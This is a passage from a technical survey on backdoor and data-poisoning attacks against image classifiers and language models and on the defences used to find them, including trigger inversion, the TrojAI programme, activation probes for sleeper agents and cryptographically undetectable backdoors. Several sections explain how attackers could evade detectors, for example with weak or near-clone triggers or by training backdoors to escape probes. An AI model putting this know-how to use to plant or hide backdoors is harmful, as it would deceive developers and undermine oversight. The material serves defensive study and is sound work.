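The method makes this difference easier to see by setting a loss threshold $\gamma$ for the early part of training. If an example's loss drops below $\gamma$, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples therefore stays near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned ones falls too fast for this to hold it there. According to the paper, poisoned examples easily reach a loss below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability above 61% for the attacker's label.

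The developer sets aside a small group of examples with unusually low loss. Later training raises the loss on this group while lowering it on everything else. This second stage is necessary because the group contains only a small part of the poison. The rest stays in the training set and keeps reinforcing the backdoor, which the model has to unlearn from the few examples set aside.

In the two-weight model, this depends heavily on a strong trigger. At a poison rate of 1% and a trigger strength of 1, the model learned the backdoor about a hundred times more slowly than the class signal. For a trigger of strength $a$, the curvature along the trigger's weight is $0.01a^2$, so the model learns the trigger faster than the class signal only if $a$ is above about 10. An attacker could probably avoid detection by using a weaker trigger, though the backdoor would be somewhat less effective. Images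 crafted by gradient matching contain no trigger at all, and there is no obvious reason for their loss to fall early.

### Limiting what any one example can do

Poisoned examples can also produce unusually large gradients. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* measured the gradients while retraining a small network on pictures of clothing, 1% of which had a white square in the corner and the false label "coat". At first the poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones, but the difference shrank as the network learned to associate the square with the label, so a developer would have to check for large gradients early in retraining.

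The paper's defence makes no attempt to identify the poison. It uses differentially private training, a method designed to stop models from revealing individual training examples, because that method limits the influence of every example. Each gradient $g_i$ longer than a limit $C$ is shortened to length $C$, and the training step includes random noise $z$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i \min\big(1,\, C/\|g_i\|\big) + z\Big)$$

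With $C = 1$, a clean gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, while a poisoned gradient of length 7 shrinks to 1. The poisoned gradient is then twice as long as the clean one instead of 14 times as long.

The main test used the feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker knew the model and its weights and added one poisoned example when the developer retrained it. For logistic regression on shopping records, a limit of 0.1 reduced attack success from 46.6% to 9.3% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a tenth. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the same limit reduced attack success from 50% to 21% but lowered the network's accuracy by 48%. A setting with added noise gave the same protection and lowered accuracy by 15%.

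An attacker with several poisoned examples can mostly overcome the limit on gradient length. If each gradient is limited to length $C$, $n$ poisoned gradients that point the same way can still contribute up to $nC$ to a step. Shortening a gradient leaves its direction unchanged, so poison crafted by gradient matching keeps its alignment. On the shopping records, at least 94.7% of these attacks succeeded at every limit tested, and the strictest limit only raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Adding enough noise reduced the attack's success to 7.1% for logistic regression and to zero for a small neural network, but these models lost 75% and 61% of their accuracy, respectively.

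The formal privacy guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned examples grows. Suppose training is private enough that one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of 1.1 (ignoring the small failure probability that such guarantees usually allow). Fifty examples could then change it by up to a factor of $1.1^{50}$, about 117, and 250 examples by up to about 22 billion. Some of the paper's useful settings add too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, so the evidence for them is only experimental.

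The paper also tested indiscriminate attacks on logistic regression, adding 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. With random false labels, the ordinary model lost 2.8% of its accuracy and the protected one lost 1.1%. Against a stronger attack that repeated three distinct images thousands of times, the ordinary model lost 17.8%, and none of the limits helped. The experiments did not test the defence against a backdoor with a trigger, although the gradient measurements used one.

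### Telling a backdoor from an honest feature

The detection methods assume that poisoned examples are unusual in some particular way. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They show that without information about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

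The two-weight model illustrates why. Suppose class +1 means "bird", $x_1 = +1$ means that a picture shows wings, and $x_2 = 1$ means that it shows a propeller. Ten of the 1,000 training pictures show wings and a propeller and have the label "not a bird". The numbers are the same as in the earlier poisoned training set, so training produces the same weights. But here the ten labels are correct, and the weight on $x_2$ helps the model tell aeroplanes from birds. An algorithm that receives only the numbers has to treat both cases the same way, because telling them apart requires knowing what $x_2$ means.

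Models trained on ordinary data can also have features that act like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found such triggers and tested whether activation clustering could detect images containing them. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets scored higher. The training data for such a model may contain no poisoned examples to find, even though an attacker could exploit the trigger.

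Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They define this formally and derive a detection algorithm with theoretical guarantees, which they report also works in practice. The assumption is plausible for a bold trigger that looks the same in every poisoned image, and it is consistent with Turner and colleagues' finding that the loss was often much lower on their triggered images than on clean ones. But a weaker trigger could again escape detection, and an unpoisoned dataset could also contain a very strong feature, such as a photo agency's watermark on most pictures of one class.

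### An effective attack that hardly changes the curvature

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, from February 2026, proves a more specific limit for kernel ridge regression, which it uses as an exact model of very wide neural networks. Such a model makes predictions by comparing an input with every training example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero as their distance grows beyond the length scale $\ell$. The attacker adds $m$ almost identical poisoned examples with the label $y^t$. A triggered input at distance $r$ from them then has its score shifted by

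$$\Delta f = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\; y^t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + m},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty on complexity. The detector in this analysis looks for high curvature of the loss as the input changes. The poison adds curvature of about $(r^2/\ell^4)(\Delta f)^2$ in one direction.

The attacker benefits from making the distance $r$ small, because the attack becomes stronger while the curvature it adds, which is its trace, becomes fainter. With $\ell = 1$, $y^t = 1$ and $m = 10n\lambda$, poison at $r = 1$ shifts the score by 0.55 and adds curvature of 0.30. At $r = 0.1$, the score shifts by 0.90 and the added curvature is 0.008, smaller by a factor of 37. As $r$ approaches 0, the poison keeps its full effect and the added curvature vanishes. The paper calls this the near-clone regime, which linear models don't have.

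The proof assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and dominate the prediction at the triggered input. It concerns curvature with respect to the input, so it does not show that the method of Tran and colleagues, which uses the covariance of features, must fail. But the paper's measurements suggest that their method might have trouble in the last layer of a real network. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, triggered images from the other nine classes had average features 1.1 to 1.8 units from the target class's average, less than the target class's own spread of 2.2 units. Without the trigger, the distances were 5.1 to 6.2 units. Tran and colleagues took their features from an earlier layer, where the poison may not yet have merged with the target class.

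As a defence, the paper adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|^2,$$

which discourages the model from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. It proves that the penalty weakens the backdoor and also the model's ability to fit the training data. (It adds that the penalty increases the effective length scale and so makes the near-clone regime harder to enter. But that regime only requires $r$ to be much smaller than $\ell$, which a larger $\ell$ makes easier.)

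The table shows tests on an image classifier with data augmentation and a poison rate of 2%. The attacker had access to the training pipeline. In other runs, where the attacker could alter only the training data, the attack was slightly less successful but the results were otherwise similar.

| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs (%) | Attack success, 90 epochs (%) | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs (%) | Attack success, 450 epochs (%) |
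|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

The strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor after 90 epochs, but not after 450, so a developer who tested the defence on a short run could easily overestimate it. Longer training, which the paper presents as a way to improve the trade-off between accuracy and safety, helps only a little when settings with similar attack success are compared. It gained 1.4 points of accuracy at about 82% attack success and nothing at about 71%.

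### Starting from a few verified examples

Khaddaj and colleagues' result applies to a developer who knows nothing about the data beyond the examples themselves. A developer who has confirmed that a few examples are poisoned can use SAGE, a method Han and colleagues published in October 2026. On CIFAR-10, SAGE needs only 22 verified examples: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

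Training a classifier on 22 examples would overfit, so SAGE doesn't train on them. It uses a separate network, trained in advance on CIFAR-100, that places similar images close together in feature space. For each remaining training image $i$, it measures the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ to each verified image $j$ and estimates the probability of poison as a weighted average,

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

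where $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. At $\tau = 13$, one of the values in the paper, an image equally similar to both poisoned examples and equally similar to all 20 clean ones is removed if the first similarity exceeds the second by about 0.18.

The attacks on single images altered 500 of the 50,000 training images. SAGE found at least 480 of these on average, but a third to a half of the 769 to 995 images it discarded were clean. Gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% (one trial in 20) with SAGE. Clean accuracy in these trials fell from about 95% to 90%. A difference in training may be responsible, because removing 2% of the data is unlikely to cause such a large drop and all the other defences in the comparison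 had a similar one.

The comparison also shows why attack success is a poor measure of detection. EPIC, a defence that drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, matched SAGE's 5% attack success in one of these tests, but the roughly 20,000 images it discarded included only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones.

SAGE was less effective against the four clean-label backdoors. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 13.1% and the success rates of the Wicked attacks to 27.2% with the stamped patch, 46.2% with the blended pattern and 34.0% with SIG. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%. FLARE, which uses activations from every layer, reduced the success rates of the Wicked attacks to 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to about 50%.

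Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. They point out that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less similar to each other, so that two verified ones would help little in finding the rest. They also assume that the verification is correct. At a poison rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. In an earlier study that they cite, professional annotators missed over 86% of poison of this type. With that miss rate, finding two would take more than 1,400 inspections.

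### Voting among models trained on separate data

Another kind of defence can guarantee individual predictions without looking for poison. The developer splits the training set into separate parts, for example 1,000, using a fixed rule that depends only on each example's content. The developer then trains a different model on each part, and the models vote on every input. Each poisoned example that the attacker adds ends up in one part, so it can affect only one model's vote.

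Suppose 700 models vote for one answer, 200 for the runner-up and 100 for others. Each added example affects only one model, and switching that model's vote from the first answer to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so a tie takes 250 switched votes. Fewer than 250 added examples therefore can't change the answer, whatever they contain and whatever the trigger is. In general, the limit is half the gap between the top two answers. If the attacker alters existing examples, each change can move an example from one part of the training data to another and affect two models, which halves the limit.

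This lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a thousandth of the data. On CIFAR-10 that is 50 images, or about five per class. Voting corrects some of these weak models' errors, but not the ones most of them share. Splitting the data into fewer parts makes each model more accurate, but the guarantee then covers fewer added examples. With 50 parts, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against only 24.

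The guarantee covers a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a share of the data, so collecting more clean data does help here. With ten times as much data and the same number of models voting, each model has ten times as much to learn from. The method is still impractical for large language models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest training run into 1,000 parts leaves 260 million tokens per part. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion, and every answer would require running 1,000 of these models.

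### Rare poison in a large text collection

In the image experiments, poisoned examples usually made up at least 1% of the training set. In pretraining text they can be far rarer. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens is 260 million documents. Suppose 250 of them are poisoned, and a filter catches every one while wrongly flagging just 0.1% of clean documents. It then flags

$$0.001 \times 260{,}000{,}000 = 260{,}000$$

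clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged document in 1,000 is poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the training text. Finding out whether an attack took place is much harder, since someone would have to read them. At one minute each, that would take over 4,300 hours, and a reader might still not recognise the poison.

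A developer who only deletes flagged text needs a filter that misses few poisoned documents. A filter that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few to plant the backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected the filter could submit 625, leaving about 250, which was enough in those experiments.

The image methods would be difficult to adapt to pretraining text. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both compare examples that share a label, and pretraining text has no labels. If a developer treated the whole collection as one class, Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures would apply only if the average features of poisoned and clean documents were about 2,500 standard deviations apart. SAGE would need at least two confirmed poisoned documents. To find them by checking documents at random, a person would have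 to read about two million, even if they recognized every poisoned document they read.

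## Detecting a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a model, or pays another firm to train one, often receives the weights without the training data. It can't filter the data for poison, so it has to look for the backdoor in the model itself. In most tests of the methods below, the people who planted the backdoors controlled the entire training process, which usually produces stronger backdoors than an attacker could plant by poisoning data alone.

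### Searching for the smallest trigger

An image of a stop sign normally has to change a great deal before a classifier labels it a speed-limit sign, but in a backdoored classifier a small trigger patch is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, and tests each class in turn as the attacker's possible target.

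For a class $y_t$, the defender looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the pattern and the mask:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(F_\theta(x'),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the model assigns every image to class $y_t$. The second penalises the total size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern still makes the model assign more than 99% of the images to $y_t$. This kind of search is called trigger inversion.

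In the two-weight model, the attacker's target class stands out because inputs need a smaller change to reach it. After poisoning, the score is $x_1 - 2x_2$, where $x_2$ can range from 0 to 1. An input from class +1 reaches the boundary when $x_2$ is 0.5. In the other direction, raising $x_2$ only lowers the score, so the defender has to change $x_1$ by 1. In the clean model, both directions take a change of 1.

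With many classes, the defender compares the sizes of the masks. If $M$ is the median size and $D$ the median distance from $M$, a class with mask size $s$ has the anomaly index

$$\frac{|s-M|}{1.4826\,D}.$$

The constant makes $1.4826\,D$ equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag any class that has an unusually small mask and an index above 2. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 80. The median is 61 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the first class has an index of 5.1 and the second only 1.1.

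They tried this on six backdoored networks. Four had learned the backdoor from training sets in which 10–20% of the images were falsely labelled and stamped with a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two came from an attack that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The smallest mask had an index above 3 in all six networks and below 2 in all the clean versions. There were only five clean networks, because two of the backdoored ones started from the same original. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still pass all five about 17% of the time.

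The test also flagged some classes the attacker had not targeted in two of the backdoored networks, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. The recovered patterns worked at least 97.5% of the time but did not always resemble the attacker's. The recovered white squares appeared in the right corner but were slightly smaller or had pixels missing. For one of the neuron-based triggers, the recovered mask was in a different part of the image and had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. The search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker used in training.

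These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and the triggers conspicuous. Later detectors still search for a trigger, but with different methods.

### How the search fails

The search uses gradient descent, so it works only if the loss slopes toward the trigger. In the two-weight model, every small increase in $x_2$ lowers the score by the same proportion, so the search can find the trigger from any starting point. A network could instead respond to a pattern only when it matches the trigger almost exactly. The loss would then be flat almost everywhere except for a narrow dip at the trigger, and the gradient would not show where the dip is. A study presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024 found that an attacker can alter this slope through the training data.

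Even without such interference, the search can stop at a poor local minimum. *Pick Your Poison*, a 2023 paper unrelated to the 2026 one on choosing poisoned examples, reports that Neural Cleanse can miss the simple patches it was designed to find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Neural Cleanse also found patterns that worked well for any class, including classes without a backdoor. One pattern looked like an aeroplane, so even a model without a backdoor could reasonably classify an image containing it as an aeroplane. The defender therefore has to rely on the size of the pattern rather than on whether one exists.

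An attacker can exploit this with a large, faint trigger. On the 55-by-47-pixel face images that Wang and colleagues used, a pattern blended over the whole image at a ratio of 0.2 has a mask size of 517, compared with 25 for the white square. The search might still find a smaller trigger with the same effect, as it did for the neuron-based triggers.

A backdoor that works on only one source class, like the one in Sleeper Agent, is also difficult to detect, because no small pattern would send images from every class to the target. The defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but this takes much longer. Searching the face recogniser took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching its 1.6 million pairs would take about 278 days.

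### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. In each round, research teams submitted detection programs, and evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen.

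The main metric was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC from trigger inversion in some of the rounds.

| Type of model | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classifier for text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
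| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Image classifier | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detector | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language model | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Teams' scores varied widely on the same models. In a February 2021 round with image classifiers, the three listed scores were 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Object detectors report many objects in each picture, which gives the search many more combinations to try, so speed mattered as much as accuracy. Neural Cleanse and similar programs took an average of 50 hours per model, and the limit was 10 minutes. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by running a short search over all the candidate boxes in a picture and continuing only with the promising ones. It correctly classified 94% of 594 models, about half of which were backdoored, compared with 61% for the older methods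 adapted to the task.

Precise triggers were also a problem for ODSCAN. An attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger and ignore similar patterns. The search then often recovers an approximation that works only 50–70% of the time, while some patches fool clean models more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones partly by how confident the model is in its answer. This overlap may also matter for data-only attacks, because Souly and colleagues found that further clean training made a backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger.

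The main alternative to searching for a trigger was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights. This takes very little computation because the defender doesn't have to run the model. It worked best on small models when the defender had a reference set of clean and backdoored ones for comparison. In large models, the backdoor changed the weights too little for the change to stand out. Detectors of both kinds were often tuned to the models of a particular round, and Reese and colleagues found them very sensitive to details such as the step size and the length of training.

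False positives persisted throughout the programme, largely because clean models had learned accidental triggers, such as an association between cows and grass. A defender may want to know about such a weakness, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

### Why text is harder to search

Searching for a trigger in text is hard for the same reason that crafting poisoned text is: a token can't be changed slightly. Researchers get around this as Bouaziz and colleagues did, by replacing the trigger's tokens with probabilities that gradient descent can adjust.

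The result, however, has to be real text rather than a mixture of tokens. A setting called temperature controls how concentrated the probabilities are. At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token, but the loss surface is so rugged that the search gets stuck. At a high temperature, the surface is smoother, but its minimum may not correspond to any actual phrase. One TrojAI team varied the temperature during the search, gradually narrowing the result to single tokens. On 1,584 text models from the programme and 120 models with stealthier backdoors, this method was more accurate than four earlier ones, with maximum gains of 12 to 43 percentage points depending on the earlier method.

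With a language model that writes free text, the defender also doesn't know what behaviour to look for. A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, but a language model could insult the user, insert a flaw into a program or switch to German. The objective for trigger inversion has to specify a particular output.

A program called BAIT avoids part of this problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered request with "Michael! He is the best!" During training, "Michael" was always followed by the same words, so the model learned to continue that way even without the trigger. The defender appends the same vocabulary token to each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all with the same words and with high probability. The defender repeats this for every token and flags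 the model if the best continuation has a certainty score above 0.9.

BAIT was tested on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. The open models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three others were OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's interface. BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for a trigger and an output together. In the TrojAI language-model round, its AUC was 1.00, including on a revised set of models it had not been tuned for.

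That perfect score applies only to backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed output string. The gibberish and language-switching backdoors of Souly and colleagues have no fixed output for BAIT to find. To enter the official round, a backdoor also had to work more than 95% of the time, and many of the data-only attacks in earlier sections do not. Evaluators later took the best detectors from four teams, all of which had scored 1.00, and ran them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied greatly, and the worst AUC was close to that of guessing. A similar check on question-answering models was more encouraging, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

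Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. The programme did not test reasoning models, agents or models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Triggers in the model's own output

Language models memorise some of their training text, so a backdoored model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers published *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner that looks for these. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these candidate triggers by their effect on the model's output probabilities and on its attention, the internal weighting that determines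 which earlier tokens influence the next one. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, or to retrain the model.

The scanner recovered a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. This result doesn't measure how often the scanner would raise a false alarm on a clean model. The method also works mainly for fixed triggers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker could train a model to ignore triggers that are close to the real one but not exact.

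*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step alone on a harder kind of trigger, obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts sampled from the backdoored model was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about the title of the fourth book and lacked the obsessive tone the backdoor requires, so it would not have activated the hidden behaviour. This kind of trigger can be phrased in thousands of ways, so there is no single string for the model to memorise.

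Poison crafted by gradient matching would be another difficult case. A scanner might recover the poisoned text, but that text would not contain the trigger.

### Probes on the model's activations

A defender can also leave the trigger undiscovered and try to catch the backdoor at the moment it activates. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 of the language models from TrojAI. For each layer, they averaged the activations on prompts that set off the backdoor ($\mu_{\text{on}}$) and on prompts that did not ($\mu_{\text{off}}$). A new prompt with activations $h$ gets the score

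$$(\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}})\cdot h.$$

A high score means that the backdoor is probably active. Probes on the best layer for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because Reese and colleagues chose the best layer using the test data. They also inserted the trigger's last word into ordinary prompts to make sure that the probes did not just recognise that word. Probes on the first layer then did no better than chance, but accuracy rose quickly in later layers and levelled off after about the fourth of 32.

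Detection worked much better when the hidden response came straight after the trigger in the poisoned examples (average AUC 0.998) than when it could come anywhere later in the text (0.865). The activations at the end of the prompt presumably contain less information about the response when the model doesn't have to begin it immediately.

These probes needed examples of triggered prompts, so the defender already had to know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that other researchers avoided this requirement on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately given backdoors for study. They trained probes on pairs of contrasting texts unrelated to the trigger, and the probes still reached an AUC above 0.99.

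A probe with a high AUC can still have a troublesome false-positive rate. If 1% of ordinary prompts score higher than every triggered prompt, and the rest score lower, the AUC is 0.99. To catch even one triggered prompt, the defender must then also flag that 1%, which is 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary prompts. An attacker who controls training and knows the probe might also train the backdoor to evade it.

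A feature inside a model can reveal a backdoor's trigger without causing the hidden behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language-switching backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch, and activating some of them made the model change language without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers beforehand. A similar attempt within TrojAI was inconclusive because the differences it found between clean and backdoored models also appeared on harmless prompts.

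### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for traces that a backdoor happens to leave. Goldwasser and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, designed their backdoors to leave no trace that an efficient test could find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker takes a finished classifier and adds a program that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, the original classifier answers. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so testing won't reveal the backdoor. Trigger inversion also fails if the tester can't see the weights. However, a defender who can inspect the model might notice the added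 program.

The second construction withstands inspection of the weights, but it applies only to certain simple models. These models compute random features, for instance by comparing the input with randomly drawn directions, and then learn a weight for each feature. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but draws the directions from a rigged distribution. Without the secret key, no efficient test can distinguish these directions from properly drawn ones. Every later step is identical to honest training, so a test that distinguished the finished models could also be used to distinguish the directions, which would contradict the cryptographic assumption.

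These proofs don't cover data-only attacks, because someone who contributes poisoned web pages can't modify the finished model or choose the random numbers used in training.

### What an attacker can hide with data alone

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples can't get the same protection. Let $V(x)$ be the attacker's secret rule, equal to 1 if $x$ contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs labelled according to $V$. If the attack works, the model misbehaves on triggered inputs and almost nowhere else, so anyone can use it to compute the rule:

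$$h_S(x) = B\big(\mathrm{Train}(S),\, x\big)$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the model shows the hidden behaviour on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Planting the backdoor therefore means learning the rule $V$ from examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and learn $V$ just as accurately. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, training on those examples can't plant it.

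Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker and defender each trained on samples with up to 10,000 triggered sequences. In one version of the trigger rule, a sequence counted as a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models applied this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, every number had a secret random weight, and the result depended on the remainder when the weighted sum was divided by 1,024. With this version, both sides did no better than guessing on new sequences. The attacker's models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly because they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

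The second rule is too small to be cryptographically secure, but it is hard for gradient descent, which is the only way an attacker's data can affect the model. Kaneko also tested three published text attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. For each, the defender's accuracy was within about 2 points of the attacker's.

Some data-only backdoors may still go undetected. The proof concerns reconstructing the secret rule from triggered examples, and a defender with only the weights may have none. A few triggered texts would identify a secret phrase, but without them a tester would have to search through every possible phrase. The theorem also doesn't cover poison whose content, as well as its labels, depends on the secret rule, so it doesn't settle what gradient matching could hide, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that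 gains cryptographic protection this way.

Kaneko tested whether a defender could obtain examples from the model itself, using trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and then checking how the backdoored model responded to them. The backdoors required between one and ten separate strings to appear together. With one or two strings, this method worked as well as having correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search targeted the exact sentence that the backdoor produces, which a real defender might not know.

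## Whether backdoored minima are sharper than clean ones

If backdoored models settled in unusually sharp minima, a defender could recognise one by its curvature, without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The defender could then repair it by moving the weights to a flatter place. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that backdoored models do settle there. A clean model has to fit only clean data, while a backdoored one has to fit clean and poisoned data at once, and in their view this double task drives training into a sharper minimum. (SAPA flattens the attacker's loss, whereas this claim concerns the loss on the training data.)

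### Measured curvature on CIFAR-10

At any point on the loss surface, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Karim and colleagues summarise them with the largest eigenvalue and the trace. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so dividing it by the number of parameters gives the average curvature.

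The experiments used a variant of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%. The reported results cover BadNets, a blended trigger, TrojanNet (which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons) and Dynamic (which generates a different trigger for each image). All four had an attack success rate of 100%.

| Attack | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
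| BadNets | 573.8 | 6,625.8 | 92.96 |
| Blended pattern | 715.5 | 7,598.3 | 94.11 |
| TrojanNet | 616.3 | 8,046.4 | 89.57 |
| Dynamic | 564.2 | 7,108.5 | 92.52 |

Four more attacks produced networks with largest eigenvalues between 514 and 718. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) reports a value of 20.1 for a clean network, so the backdoored networks were 26 to 36 times sharper. Moving the weights a distance of 0.05 in the sharpest direction would raise the loss by about 0.03 in the clean network and 0.72 in the BadNets one. The difference became clear late in training, after about 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and attack success had nearly levelled off.

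A gap that large is unlikely to be noise, even though each Hessian in the 2024 paper comes from a single batch of 200 images. It is less clear what the gap measures, because the two papers describe the calculation differently. Karim and colleagues said in 2023 that they computed the loss on clean training data, but in 2024 they said that they used training images with their true labels, including images that contain the trigger. Yet both papers report the same values for the four attacks in the table.

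The difference matters because a backdoored model gives triggered images the attacker's label, so its loss on those images with their true labels is high. Training did not minimize that loss, and the model is not at a minimum of it. If the 2024 description is right, the figures measure the curvature of the loss surface at a point on a slope rather than the sharpness of a minimum.

These attacks also used a lot of poison and noticeably reduced clean accuracy. The eight backdoored networks scored 1.1 to 6.6 points below the clean network's 95.21%, whereas Sleeper Agent lowered clean accuracy by about 0.15 points. The two clean-label attacks among the eight had a poison rate of 80%, presumably of the target class, since that class holds only a tenth of the images. Learning the poison seems to have interfered with learning the clean data, and a backdoor that doesn't reduce accuracy might not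 have the same effect on sharpness.

### An upper bound on curvature

Karim and colleagues support the measurements with a theorem about how fast gradients can change. A gradient is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any two parameter settings,

$$\|\nabla\ell(x,\theta_1)-\nabla\ell(x,\theta_2)\| \le L\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

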